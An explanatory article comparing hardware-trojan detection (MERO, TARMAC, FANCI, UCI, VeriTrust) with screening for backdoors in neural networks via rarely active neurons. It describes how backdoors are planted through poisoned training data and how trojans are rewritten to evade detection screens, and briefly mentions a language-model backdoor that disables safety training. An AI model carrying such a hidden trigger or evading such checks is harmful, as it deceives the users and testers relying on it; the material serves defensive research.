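# Rarely firing internal units as hiding places for backdoors and sleeper behaviours

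## Hidden behaviour in chips and in neural networks

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's design that stays inactive until a rare condition occurs. Its counterpart in machine learning is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour in a trained neural network that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. To pass the buyer's tests, either one must have no visible effect while those tests run. Chip-security researchers therefore concentrate their search on signals that hardly ever take one of their two values, because an attacker who wants a rarely activated trojan has good reason to connect it there. Neural networks also have internal parts that are inactive on almost every ordinary input, and researchers first saw backdoors at work in such parts. This raises the question of whether the same search would find backdoors in networks.

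The threat to neural networks is still mostly confined to the laboratory. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the TrojAI research programme to detect and remove backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that most publicly known cases are academic demonstrations, and that trials of the programme's detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack. Nearly all the evidence about where backdoors sit therefore comes from networks that researchers backdoored themselves.

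### Circuits, triggers and payloads

A digital circuit consists of gates connected by wires. Each wire, called a net (or "node" in some papers), carries a 0 or a 1 at any moment. A gate computes its output from its inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, a NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and a two-input XOR gate outputs 1 only when its inputs differ. The full list of gates and connections is called the netlist.

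A hardware trojan has a trigger, the condition that switches it on, and a payload, the harmful effect that follows. In an example from *MERO*, by Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, the trojan activates when three signals have the values *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1, and it then corrupts the value on a fourth net, *S*. A NOT gate on *a* and a three-input AND gate are enough to detect this combination. For the payload, *AdaTest* (2022) assumes an XOR gate on the target net. The XOR gate flips *S* when the AND gate outputs 1. Otherwise it passes *S* through unchanged, and the chip computes what its designers intended.

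A trojan's trigger can also depend on time. In a second example from Chakraborty and colleagues, a three-bit counter advances whenever *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 at a clock tick, and the malfunction starts when the counter reaches a particular value. The payload can also leak data without changing the chip's arithmetic. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) describes a design in which the trigger operates a switch that routes secret data to an output.

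How long such a trojan stays inactive depends on the nets that feed its trigger. *COVERT* (2026) measures a net's rarity by running ordinary programs on a simulated chip, estimating how often the net is 0 and how often it is 1, and taking the smaller of the two. A net is rare if this number falls below a chosen threshold. If *a*, *b* and *c* each independently take the value the trigger needs on one input pattern in ten, all three do so together on one pattern in a thousand. With four independent nets at one in a hundred each, this happens on one pattern in a hundred million.

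The tester also does not know which nets to drive. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a circuit with 150 rare nets and a trigger that uses four of them, which makes about 20 million possible combinations. Standard factory tests offer little help because they look for manufacturing defects, whose behaviour engineers know well. *MERS* (Huang, Bhunia and Mishra) points out that these tests do not look for added functions. Even a test that activates the trojan reveals nothing unless the corrupted value reaches an output that the tester can observe.

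### Neurons that stay at zero

A neural network computes with numbers where a circuit computes with 0s and 1s. Its basic element, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function φ:

output = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons form layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training sets the weights and biases. φ is often the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, call a neuron active when its output is greater than zero and dormant when it is zero. By extension, a neuron is dormant over a whole set of clean inputs (ordinary inputs without the trigger) if its output is zero or close to zero for all of them.

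A negative bias is enough to produce a rarely firing unit. For example, a neuron in a traffic-sign classifier could have two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first measures an ordinary feature of the image, such as the amount of red, and the second measures how strongly a yellow sticker is present. Their weights could be 0.5 and 3, with a bias of −1.

| Image | x₁ | x₂ | Sum with bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
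| Stop sign | 0.6 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Very red street scene | 1.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Stop sign with a yellow leaf on it | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Stop sign, sticker half covered | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Stop sign with the sticker | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The red alone never lifts the sum above zero, so the neuron is dormant on clean images. Suppose the last layer gives the stop sign a score of 6 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit", and this neuron feeds into the "speed limit" score with a weight of 4. On a clean sign, the neuron adds nothing and the network outputs "stop". With the sticker, it adds 9.2, which raises "speed limit" to 11.2 and changes the output to "speed limit". With the sticker half covered, it adds only 3.2, so "stop" still has the higher score, 6 to 5.2.

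A single ReLU neuron can reproduce the three-signal trigger from the chip. With inputs *a*, *b* and *c*, weights −1, 1 and 1, and a bias of −1, the neuron outputs 1 when *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1. For the other seven combinations, the sum is zero or negative, so the neuron outputs zero.

The resemblance is imperfect because a net in a chip has two values, while an activation can take any size. "Rarely active" therefore has to cover neurons that are often slightly active as well as neurons that are seldom active at all. The hidden behaviour is also inserted differently. A chip attacker chooses the nets and adds gates. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) notes that a network attacker would ideally add a second network to recognise the trigger, but the user normally fixes the architecture in advance. The attacker instead has to find weights that make the existing neurons recognise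 the trigger, which *BadNets* does by training on examples that contain the trigger and carry wrong labels. Nobody chooses which neurons will respond. Training may concentrate the response in a few otherwise dormant neurons, as in the table, but it doesn't have to.

### Who plants a backdoor, and what the defender holds

Training a large network is expensive, and most opportunities for an attacker arise when users rely on others for part of the work. Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends an architecture and training data to an outside trainer and receives finished weights. This trainer has the most power of any attacker, because it can add training examples, change the training settings or set weights by hand. They also consider a supplier who puts a backdoored model in a public repository, from which a user downloads it and adapts it to a new task. The backdoor can survive this adaptation.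 When they retrained a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

An attacker who can only poison training data controls much less. The attacker in *SCR* (2026) contributes some of the training images and can alter those images and, if necessary, their labels, but has no influence on the model or how the victim trains it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives an everyday example, in which an attacker publishes a poisoned dataset on GitHub or Hugging Face and waits for others to train on it. Reese and colleagues also consider employees with legitimate access, and attackers who buy expired web domains from which developers still download parts of large datasets.

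Chips have a similar supply chain. Chakraborty and colleagues worry about the factory that makes the chip, while *Contrastive Graph Convolutional Networks for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) lists threats from suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks, compromised design software, outside designers and malicious insiders.

Two numbers measure the success of an attack on a network. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. The success rate needs adjusting when the attacker wants any wrong answer rather than a particular one, because the network would have misclassified some of those inputs without the trigger. For this case, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg use one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean inputs. By this formula, an attack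 on a network that is right on 90% of clean inputs and 9% of triggered ones has a success rate of 90%.

The attacker has to keep clean accuracy high because the user checks it. In *BadNets*, the user accepts a model only if its accuracy on a private set of test images reaches an agreed level. That private set is also the defender's main resource. In *Fine-Pruning*, the defender has the returned weights and a clean dataset that the attacker has never seen, but does not know the trigger. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and describes access to a clean dataset as a standard assumption in the field. Nearly 60% of the defences it analyses work on an already trained model.

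Some papers assume that the defender has more access or knowledge than this. In *SCR* the defender has all the training data and controls the training, unlike the buyer of a finished model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), a paper on language models, assumes that the defender knows the attacker's goal, such as making the model ignore its safety training. The relevant position for a search through rarely active parts is the buyer's. With the weights, the buyer can run any clean input through the network and record the activation of every neuron, but has no example of the trigger and no assurance that one exists.

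### The analogy with hardware trojans

In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) compared a trained network to a circuit block that a chip designer gets from an outside vendor, and asked what a dishonest vendor could put into it. Their example is a face-recognition system for a locked building, which the vendor has trained to mistake a spy's face for an authorised person's. They saw two similarities to a hardware trojan. The product works correctly on the vast majority of inputs, so testing alone is unlikely to expose the trojan. The trojan also activates only in rare conditions, and the product then behaves very differently from a clean one.

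The researchers trained a small network with 300 hidden neurons to read handwritten digits. Alongside 60,000 handwritten digits, the training data included 864 images of the numeral 4 in computer fonts, all labelled with a digit of the attacker's choice. They made ten networks this way, one for each possible label, and an eleventh without a trojan. One of the ten used the correct label, 4, so only nine were attacks. On average, 99.2% of unseen printed 4s produced the chosen label. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 97.77% with the trojan and 97.97% without. No amount of testing on the handwritten digits could have exposed the trojan, because those tests contained no printed digits.

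Liu, Xie and Srivastava also named two differences between chips and neural networks that make the defender's job harder: a network computes approximately, and its users tolerate an occasional mistake. A single wrong output from a chip proves that something is broken, but a digit reader makes mistakes routinely. At the accuracies above, the clean network misreads about 203 of 10,000 digits and the trojaned ones about 223, and nothing about a mistake shows whether a trojan caused it. The TrojAI teams later ran into a more fundamental version of the problem. Reese and colleagues report that models trained without tampering pick up shortcuts from their data, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds, and that an attacker can exploit these "natural trojans" much like planted ones.

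The other difference is what the defender can compare the product with. Chip testers often have a golden version, one they know to be free of trojans. Gohil and colleagues generate their tests from a golden netlist, and the functional tests that Huang and colleagues describe compare a chip's outputs with golden values. Somebody who buys a network because training one is too expensive has no clean version to compare it with. This difference is less sharp than it looked in 2017. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) reports that a golden chip is often difficult and expensive to obtain for complex modern designs, and that the detection contest for which its method was built requires entrants to work without one. Still, a chip designer can usually say what the correct output for a given input would be, whereas the correct behaviour of a face-recognition network is specified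 only by labelled examples.

*Neural Trojans* tested three defences, none of which involved inspecting individual neurons. The first flagged unusual inputs and caught 99.8% of the triggers, but it also rejected 12.2% of legitimate digits. The second passed every input through another network that distorts unfamiliar images, which disabled 90.2% of the triggers. The third trained the suspect network further on clean digits, which reduced the triggers' success rate to 5.9% and lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points.

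### From silent behaviour to quiet parts

Chip researchers were already designing tests that drive a circuit's nets to values they rarely take, and Gu and colleagues had noticed neurons in a backdoored network that became active only when the trigger was present. Together with the analogy between chips and networks, this work suggests that hidden behaviour, which is silent during testing, sits in internal parts that are also quiet then, so the defender should search those parts. Activation-frequency screening applies this idea to neural networks. The defender records how often or how strongly each unit is active on clean inputs and treats the quietest units as suspects. A unit here is any internal part whose activity the defender can record, whether a single neuron or a larger component.

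It is fairly safe to assume that a backdoor stays silent on clean inputs, because a buyer who noticed it would reject the product. It is much less certain that the backdoor depends on parts that are rarely active, because a rare event can be a combination of common ones. Twenty independent nets that are each 1 half of the time are all 1 together on about one pattern in a million. Searching a chip for rarely active nets may still work, because some gate must detect the combination, and that gate's output is itself rarely active. The design of a neural network doesn't guarantee that any neuron has that role.

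Parts may also be quiet for harmless reasons, and these are harder to rule out with a small clean dataset. For example, a neuron might respond to a genuine road sign that appears in one image out of 5,000. A clean set of 1,000 images has about an 82% chance of not including the sign, and the neuron would then look exactly like the dormant one in the table.

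## MERO: testing chips by activating their rare signals

In 2009 Chakraborty and colleagues turned the idea of searching rarely active nets into a test procedure called MERO (Multiple Excitation of Rare Occurrence). Researchers were still comparing new methods with it in 2023. The defender has a netlist known to be free of trojans and wants to test chips that somebody may have altered later. MERO produces a list of input patterns that is short enough to run and likely to activate an added trojan. If a chip's outputs differ from those predicted from the netlist, the chip contains something that isn't in the design.

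The defender can't test for every possible trojan. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of c880, a circuit of only 451 gates from the ISCAS collection that researchers use to compare testing methods. It has about a billion possible triggers of up to four nets, and about 100 billion possible trojans when the payload's position is also counted. MERO is therefore designed to make any given trojan likely to activate during testing.

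### Finding the rare nets

The signal probability of a net is the share of input patterns on which it is 1, and it depends on the gates before it. Jayasena and Mishra (2023), in *Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction*, give the example of an AND gate whose two inputs are each 1 half of the time. The output is 1 on one of the four input combinations, so its signal probability is 0.25. If two such outputs are independent and feed another AND gate, the signal probability of its output is 0.0625. A long run of similar gates can therefore make a signal very rare without any attacker. Jayasena and Mishra also compared six designs for a 64-bit adder, all of which compute the same sums. One had much rarer signals than the others because some of its paths consisted entirely of NAND gates (an AND followed by a NOT).

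Nets in a real circuit often share inputs, so multiplying probabilities gate by gate can give wrong answers. Chakraborty and colleagues instead estimated the probabilities by simulating 100,000 random input patterns. They listed a net as rare if its less likely value, called its rare value, had a probability of at most 0.2.

The theory does not determine a particular threshold. *AdaTest* measured rarity by the probability that a net changes value, and its experiments used a threshold of 0.1 for two families of circuits and 0.0005 for two circuits from a third, to keep the rare lists at a similar size. A second paper by Jayasena and Mishra, *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*, describes the trade-off. Raising the threshold lengthens the list, which covers more of the nets an attacker might use but makes test generation slower.

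Simulation also can't distinguish a signal that changes very rarely from one that never changes. Jayasena and Mishra ran 10,000 random simulations on each of five processor and cryptographic designs, then traced the rare-looking signals back through the circuit. Between 5% and 27% of them were constants, which can't be used as a trigger.

### Building the test set

MERO starts with a large pool of random patterns. It simulates each pattern to count how many rare nets take their rare value, then sorts the patterns from highest count to lowest. It then goes down the list and flips each pattern's bits one at a time, keeping a flip only if it raises the count. For example, the pattern 1011 might put three rare nets at their rare values. If flipping the second bit raises the count to four, 1111 replaces 1011. If flipping the third bit then lowers the count to two, MERO undoes that flip.

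The improved pattern joins the test set if it adds to the count of at least one rare net that has taken its rare value fewer than N times. The process stops when every rare net has reached N. Chakraborty and colleagues adapted this use of repetition from factory testing, where engineers expose each modelled defect with several different patterns because the extra patterns also tend to catch defects that nobody modelled.

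These steps don't involve the trojan itself, because it is not in the netlist. The trigger's output may well be the rarest net in an altered chip, but the defender has no record of that net and can't put it on the list. MERO works with the original nets to which an attacker would probably connect a trojan. In activation-frequency screening, by contrast, the buyer of a neural network records activity inside the finished product, where the backdoor already is. MERO also activates the rare nets after listing them, so it more closely resembles neural-network defences that try to activate quiet neurons.

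### How often a trigger is likely to fire

Suppose a trigger needs the rare values of q nets, which occur with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_q, and the defender applies T random patterns. On average, the first net takes its rare value T·p₁ times. For this to reach N, T has to be at least N/p₁. Chakraborty and colleagues write T = c·N/p₁, where c is 1 or more and depends on the actual test set. If the nets are independent, they all take their rare values together with probability p₁·p₂·…·p_q. The expected number of activations, S, is this probability multiplied by T:

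S = T·p₁·p₂·…·p_q = c·N·p₂·…·p_q

If a trigger consists of four independent nets with a probability of 0.1 each, and N = 1000 and c = 1, the test has 10,000 patterns and S = 1000 × 0.1³ = 1. If the probabilities are 0.05, the test has 20,000 patterns, but S falls to 1000 × 0.05³ = 0.125. The defender would have to raise N to 8,000, which means 160,000 patterns, to bring S back to 1. The table gives S for other triggers with the same N and c.

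| Probability of each rare value | 2 nets | 4 nets | 6 nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 8 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.125 | 0.0003 |

An expected value of 1 doesn't guarantee an activation. If each pattern has an independent chance of activating the trigger, the probability of at least one activation is about 63% when S is 1 and about 12% when it is 0.125.

The formula is only a rough guide to MERO because MERO's patterns are not random. The algorithm favours patterns that put many rare nets at their rare values at once, so a trigger made of nets that can easily take their rare values together should fire more often than expected from S. Other combinations of nets can never take their rare values on the same pattern. In simulations of two circuits, coverage rose with N up to about 200 and then stayed nearly constant. Chakraborty and colleagues used N = 1000 for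 most experiments.

A trojan with a counter takes effect only after several activations of its trigger, up to eight for a three-bit counter. On three of the larger circuits, Chakraborty and colleagues tested trojans with triggers of two rare nets and counters of up to 32 states. Random patterns detected 92.6% of the trojans without a counter and 78.2% of those with 32 states. MERO's detection rate fell less, from 93.6% to 87.7%.

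### Results on eight circuits

The main experiment used eight ISCAS circuits with between 1,010 and 6,500 nets, N = 1000 and a threshold of 0.2. For each circuit, the researchers generated up to 100,000 trojans by drawing two or four trigger nets at random from the rare list and adding a random payload net. They discarded trojans whose trigger condition no input could satisfy. Trigger coverage is the share of the remaining trojans that a test set activates, and trojan coverage is the share that it detects. MERO competed with standard tests for manufacturing faults and with 100,000 random patterns. These are the averages over the eight circuits:

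| Test set | Activated, 2 nets | Detected, 2 nets | Activated, 4 nets | Detected, 4 nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fault tests | 74.6% | 58.1% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random patterns | 98.8% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 99.4% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

MERO's test sets contained 14,534 patterns on average, about 85% fewer than the random set. The reduction ranged from 67% to 95% depending on the circuit. However, generating and evaluating the tests took about 13.5 hours per circuit on average, and nearly 45 hours for the slowest.

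MERO's gains in coverage varied more between circuits than its reductions in test length did. For trojans with four trigger nets, MERO raised trojan coverage from the 30.3% achieved by random patterns to 90.2% on the circuit c2670, and from 38.0% to 68.4% on s15850. These two circuits account for all of the average gain over random patterns. On three of the other six circuits, random patterns detected more trojans than MERO did, and on a fourth the two tied.

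Random patterns probably do so well because a threshold of 0.2 includes nets that aren't very rare. If four independent nets each take their rare value with a probability of exactly 0.2, all four do so together on about one random pattern in 625, or about 160 times in 100,000 patterns.

### Activated but not detected

In every row of the table, the tests detect fewer trojans than they activate. On c2670, random patterns activated 98.7% of the trojans with two trigger nets but detected only 53.8%. An active trojan goes undetected if other gates block the corrupted value before it reaches an output. For example, if the corrupted net feeds an AND gate whose other input is 0, the gate outputs 0 whether the value is right or wrong.

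MERO chooses patterns by the number of rare nets they activate and ignores whether an error would be visible. On average it still detected more trojans than the random patterns, and the gain in detection was larger than the gain in activation. With four trigger nets, the gains were 10.5 and 4.8 percentage points respectively. Chakraborty and colleagues suggested also favouring patterns that make more nets observable from the outputs. On a small circuit, c432, this improved trojan coverage by 6.5% with a negligible loss in trigger coverage. Adding five observation points to the same circuit improved trojan coverage by about 4%, but requires changing the chip's design.

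In 2015 Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Improved Test Pattern Generation for Hardware Trojan Detection*, presented a method that also considered whether a Trojan's effects would reach an output. They generated test patterns with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates good candidates. Each candidate earned points for the rare nets it activated, and extra points for trigger combinations that few earlier patterns had reached. For the combinations the genetic algorithm failed to activate, typically 5–10% of the sample, they used a SAT solver, a program that either finds inputs satisfying a logical condition or shows that none exist. Finally, they simulated errors on possible payload nets and kept the patterns that carried those errors to an output.

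### What the coverage figures assume

On average, 724 of the 2,857 nets in each circuit were on the rare list, about a quarter, though the share ranged from 8% to 49% across circuits. All of these nets belong to the original, harmless design, so rarity is almost no evidence that a net is harmful. MERO uses the list only to decide where to direct the test patterns.

A designer can shorten the list of rare signals somewhat by making the chip more compact. In *Design for Trust*, Jayasena and Mishra compared versions of five designs, each optimised for chip area to different degrees by standard software. The most compact versions had 3% to 12% fewer rare signals than the least compact, and MERO generated tests for them in 6% to 14% less time.

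The simulated trojans came from the same rare list that MERO used to build its tests, so the average of 82.8% is the share of trojans detected if the attacker uses nets that the defender has already selected. Chakraborty and colleagues assumed that conventional tests would find a trojan with more common trigger nets. This is reasonable for a small trigger, since two independent nets that each take their trigger value with a probability of 0.3 will do so together on 9% of patterns. The assumption doesn't necessarily hold for a trigger that combines many common signals, and chip researchers have since built trojans that avoid rare nets. Larger triggers do need more gates, which may show up in measurements of the chip's power consumption or timing. Partly for this reason, Saha and colleagues limited their analysis to triggers of at most four nets.

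Coverage also depends on how rare the complete trigger is. Saha and colleagues argued that an attacker cares about the probability of the whole combination rather than that of each net, and they evaluated their tests on trojans whose triggers fire on fewer than one random pattern in a million. With N = 1000 and a threshold of 0.1, MERO detected 31.9% of these trojans in the circuit c7552, compared with 84.5% of four-net trojans in the same circuit in 2009. MERO's average over eight circuits was about 35%, while Saha and colleagues' method averaged 66%.

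Saha and colleagues also found that lowering the threshold doesn't necessarily help against such trojans. Coverage was best for thresholds between 0.08 and 0.12. Above this range, the tests concentrated on triggers that were easy to activate, and below it, too few usable combinations remained to build a good test set. They suggested that a careful attacker would avoid the rarest combinations, because there are so few that a tester could check them all.

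### Activating many rare nets at once

The example from Gohil and colleagues has 150 rare nets, so a defender who wrote a separate pattern for each four-net trigger would need about 20 million patterns. But one pattern can cover many triggers. A pattern that puts ten rare nets at their rare values activates all 210 four-net triggers that an attacker could make from them, and a pattern that does this for 50 rare nets activates 230,300. If no two patterns covered the same trigger, 88 patterns of the larger kind would be enough for all 20 million combinations. Real circuits don't divide this neatly, but the calculation shows why later methods search for large groups of compatible rare nets, meaning nets that a single input can put at their rare values together. MERO changes one bit at a time, which is a weak way to find such groups.

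*Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans* (Lyu and Mishra, 2021) treats trigger activation as a graph problem. Each rare signal is a point, and a line joins two points if both signals can take their rare values at the same time. The paper's method, TARMAC, searches for groups in which every pair is joined and to which no other signal can be added without breaking that rule. A solver then constructs an input pattern for each group. Gohil and colleagues cite a 71-fold average improvement for TARMAC over MERO, and a trigger coverage of 0.2% for MERO on a MIPS processor.

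Gohil and colleagues' own method, DETERRENT, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program starts with one rare net and adds others. Its reward is the square of the number of compatible nets, so doubling a group's size quadruples the reward. After training, a SAT solver turns the largest groups into test patterns. The researchers inserted 100 random four-net trojans in each circuit. On the four circuits they averaged over, DETERRENT activated 95.8% of the trojans, TARMAC 83.5% and random patterns 27.8%.

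MERO reduced the number of patterns by an average of 169-fold compared with earlier methods, but this average depends heavily on two circuits, where eight and six patterns replaced several thousand. On the other five, the reduction was between 1.01-fold and about fivefold. The result on the MIPS processor is more impressive, because 1,304 patterns activated 97% of the triggers while 25,000 random patterns activated none. All these figures are for trigger coverage, so they don't measure how many of the activated trojans a tester would have noticed.

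In *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans*, Jayasena and Mishra generated test patterns more directly. They had a commercial test-generation tool treat each rare signal as a wire stuck at its common value. To detect this imaginary defect, the tool has to find an input that gives the signal its rare value. By repeating the request with different constraints on the inputs, they obtained up to N different patterns for each signal. MERO had often activated signals fewer than N times. In one cryptographic module with 1,000 rare signals and N = 100, MERO failed to activate about 340 of them even once, while the new method activated about 780 the full 100 times.

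On seven ISCAS circuits, with triggers of one to six rare signals, Jayasena and Mishra measured average trojan coverage of 29.8% for MERO and 94.2% for this method. A second version, which looked for large compatible groups, reached 100%. The size of the gap calls for caution because their figure for MERO on c2670 was 27.6%, compared with 90.2% in the original experiment with four trigger nets. The wider range of triggers may explain part of this difference, but Jayasena and Mishra were also testing a competing method and used a different version of the circuit.

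The new methods detect fewer trojans in complete processors. Jayasena and Mishra applied the version that reached 100% to two RISC-V cores with about 353,000 and 498,000 signals. It detected 59.1% and 54.8% of the trojans when considering only the 130 rarest signals in each core. Commercial chips are far larger. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, note that ISCAS circuits typically contain thousands of gates, while production netlists contain tens to hundreds of millions of standard cells, the ready-made blocks from which designers assemble a chip.

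MERO needs a netlist, which the buyer of a ready-made processor usually doesn't have. For the 2026 method *COVERT*, researchers instead listed rare events in an open-source processor, such as a misaligned memory access, and used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write programs that cause them. If a program failed to compile or didn't cause the event, the model tried again with the error or some successful examples. The researchers then ran the finished programs on simulations of two other processors, whose internal designs they hadn't used to write the programs. At a threshold of 0.05, the programs activated 253 of 304 rare events (83%) on the first and 86 of 101 (85%) on the second.

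*COVERT* reports no direct comparison with MERO. Its percentages measure an easier task than MERO's results for four trigger nets, because each event counts as a complete trigger. When the researchers combined several events into one trigger on the first processor, coverage ranged from nearly 100% in the parts that decode instructions and do arithmetic to about 60% in the part that fetches instructions from memory. That part depends on the state of the cache, and the model's short, looping programs rarely produce the long and varied execution needed to change it.

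## Screens for unused logic, and the chip trojans built to pass them

MERO compares finished chips with a netlist that the defender trusts. If a dishonest engineer or an outside supplier puts the trojan in the design, there is no trusted netlist, and every chip made from the design contains the trojan. Between 2010 and 2013, researchers published three screens that search such a design for logic that does nothing in normal use. Like activation-frequency screening, they examine the suspect product itself.

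Zhang, Yuan and Xu, in *DeTrust* (2014), illustrate all three on one small circuit. Its normal inputs are d₁ and d₂, and it should output 1 when both are 1. A trojan adds two trigger inputs, t₁ and t₂. When both of these are 1, the circuit ignores d₁ and outputs the value of d₂. With each product standing for AND, this gives:

output = d₁d₂ OR t₁t₂d₂

The output is wrong only when d₁ = 0 and the other three inputs are 1, which is one of the 16 input combinations.

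### Unused Circuit Identification

*Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) introduced Unused Circuit Identification (UCI). UCI lists every pair of signals (s, t) in which data can flow from s to t, directly or through other gates. It then runs the verification tests, which designers use to check a design against its specification, and deletes a pair as soon as s and t differ. Registers hold a value until the next clock tick, so if the data passes through any, UCI compares t with an earlier value of s to match the delay. The surviving pairs are suspect because a plain wire from s to t could replace the logic between them without changing any test result.

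In the example, the signal d₁d₂ and the output form such a pair. They agree on every test that doesn't set both trigger inputs to 1, so UCI flags the gate that joins the trojan to the normal logic. UCI looks for logic that made no difference during the tests rather than for quiet nets, so it can flag this gate even if both signals switch constantly between 0 and 1.

Hicks and colleagues considered a simpler screen that flags lines of the design's source code that the tests never execute. They rejected it because an attacker can write a trojan whose lines all run during testing even though its full trigger never occurs.

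They tried UCI on Leon3, an open-source processor, after adding three trojans of their own. One gave ordinary programs the privileges reserved for the operating system, one redirected memory accesses, and one was the first stage of an attack that runs hidden code. Each version started with about 3,000 pairs. The tests supplied with the processor cut this to between 103 and 110, and official certification tests to between 87 and 94. Further tests, which the researchers wrote to fill gaps, left between 39 and 46. All three trojans were still on the list, along with 38 harmless pairs in each version.

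Nobody had to inspect those 38 pairs, because a companion system, BlueChip, bypassed all the flagged logic and let software take over whenever the chip would have used it. BlueChip stopped all three attacks, although the processor couldn't continue working after one of them. It slowed programs by about 1.7% on average.

### FANCI's measure of influence

FANCI (Functional Analysis for Nearly-Unused Circuit Identification), which researchers at Columbia University published in 2013, runs no tests. It works from the truth table of each wire, which lists the wire's value for every combination of the inputs that feed it. The control value of an input is a fraction:

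control value = rows in which flipping the input changes the output / all rows

For the example circuit, the control values are as follows.

| Input | Rows in which flipping it changes the output | Control value |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 6 of 16 | 0.375 |
| d₂ | 10 of 16 | 0.625 |
| t₁ | 2 of 16 | 0.125 |
| t₂ | 2 of 16 | 0.125 |

The trigger inputs have less influence than the normal ones, but the difference is small because the trigger is so short. A trigger that responds only to a particular 32-bit value is easier to recognise. If a single AND gate with 32 inputs detects that value, flipping one input changes the output only when the other 31 are all 1. This happens in two of the truth table's 2³² rows, one for each value of the flipped input. Each input therefore has a control value of 2/2³² = 2⁻³¹, or about one in 2.1 billion.

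FANCI can't go through four billion rows, so it estimates control values from a sample. *DeTrust* used samples of 32,768 rows in its experiments. The chance that a sample of that size includes a row where a given input of the AND gate affects its output is about one in 65,000. The estimate will therefore almost always be zero, and the verdict will be the same.

FANCI combines the control values of each wire's inputs, for example by taking their mean or median, and flags the wire if the result is below a threshold. According to Zhang and colleagues, FANCI's designers suggested a threshold of 0.001. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) also used a second measure, triviality, which is how close a wire comes to always having the same value. The mean was usually better at finding triggers, and triviality at finding payloads.

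### VeriTrust's redundant inputs

*VeriTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013) relies on the fact that a circuit's normal function doesn't need the trojan's trigger inputs. It examines every signal that enters a register or leaves the chip, and records which combinations of that signal's inputs occurred during the verification tests. For all other combinations, it lets the signal take any value. An input is redundant, and therefore suspect, if those values can be chosen so that the signal doesn't depend on it.

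In the example, the tests may cover all 12 combinations in which t₁ and t₂ are not both 1, and on these the output equals d₁d₂. If the four untested combinations also follow d₁d₂, neither t₁ nor t₂ affects the output, so VeriTrust flags both. Incomplete tests cause false alarms in the same way. If no test set d₂ to 0, the output would equal d₁ on every tested combination, and the harmless input d₂ would look redundant.

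Zhang and colleagues concluded that VeriTrust was guaranteed to find any trojan that leaves the normal functions intact and has its own trigger inputs. They excluded trojans that replace part of the normal function, which ordinary tests are likely to expose, and trojans that are always active, such as extra gates that slow the chip down.

### Results on the Trust-Hub trojans

Researchers usually compare detectors on Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with known trojans. For *VeriTrust*, Zhang and colleagues moved 28 Trust-Hub trojans and five others into a design built around the OpenRISC processor, which came with 17 tests. They left 14 of the Trust-Hub trojans unchanged and rewrote the other 14 in a style meant to pass UCI. They counted a trojan as detected if any part of it was flagged as suspect.

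| Trojans | Detected by UCI | Detected by VeriTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 14 from Trust-Hub, original form | 14 | 14 |
| 14 from Trust-Hub, rewritten | 2 | 14 |
| 5 others | 3 | 5 |

UCI detected the two rewritten trojans only because the 17 tests were too few to exercise part of their triggers. With a suitable threshold, FANCI can also detect every Trust-Hub trojan, according to *DeTrust*. But the Trust-Hub trojans were easy to detect in their original form. Even the simple screen for unexecuted lines found 11 of the 12 unmodified trojans in source code, ten of which came from Trust-Hub.

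All three screens also flag harmless logic. VeriTrust's final list of suspects was shorter than UCI's but of the same order of magnitude. The number FANCI flags depends on the threshold, and *Scalable Hardware Trojan Activation by Interleaving Concrete Simulation and Symbolic Execution* (Ahmed, Farahmandi and colleagues, 2018) lists a high false positive rate as FANCI's main weakness.

A 2013 contest was a harder test of FANCI than the benchmarks. Research teams from several continents chose or invented designs and hid one trojan in each. Waksman and colleagues, who included FANCI's developers, had about three days to find the trojans, with roughly an hour of manual analysis per design. They caught every stealthy trojan, including one with a 66-bit trigger, but missed most of the frequently active ones, such as one that switched on whenever the chip was reset.

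FANCI ignores frequently active trojans by design, on the assumption that ordinary tests will find them, so Waksman and colleagues recommended using it alongside those tests. They also reported that the prototype mostly didn't analyse logic across registers, which made designs with many registers take much longer to interpret. One team built a trojan that combined many registers with a frequently active trigger, and FANCI did not easily detect it.

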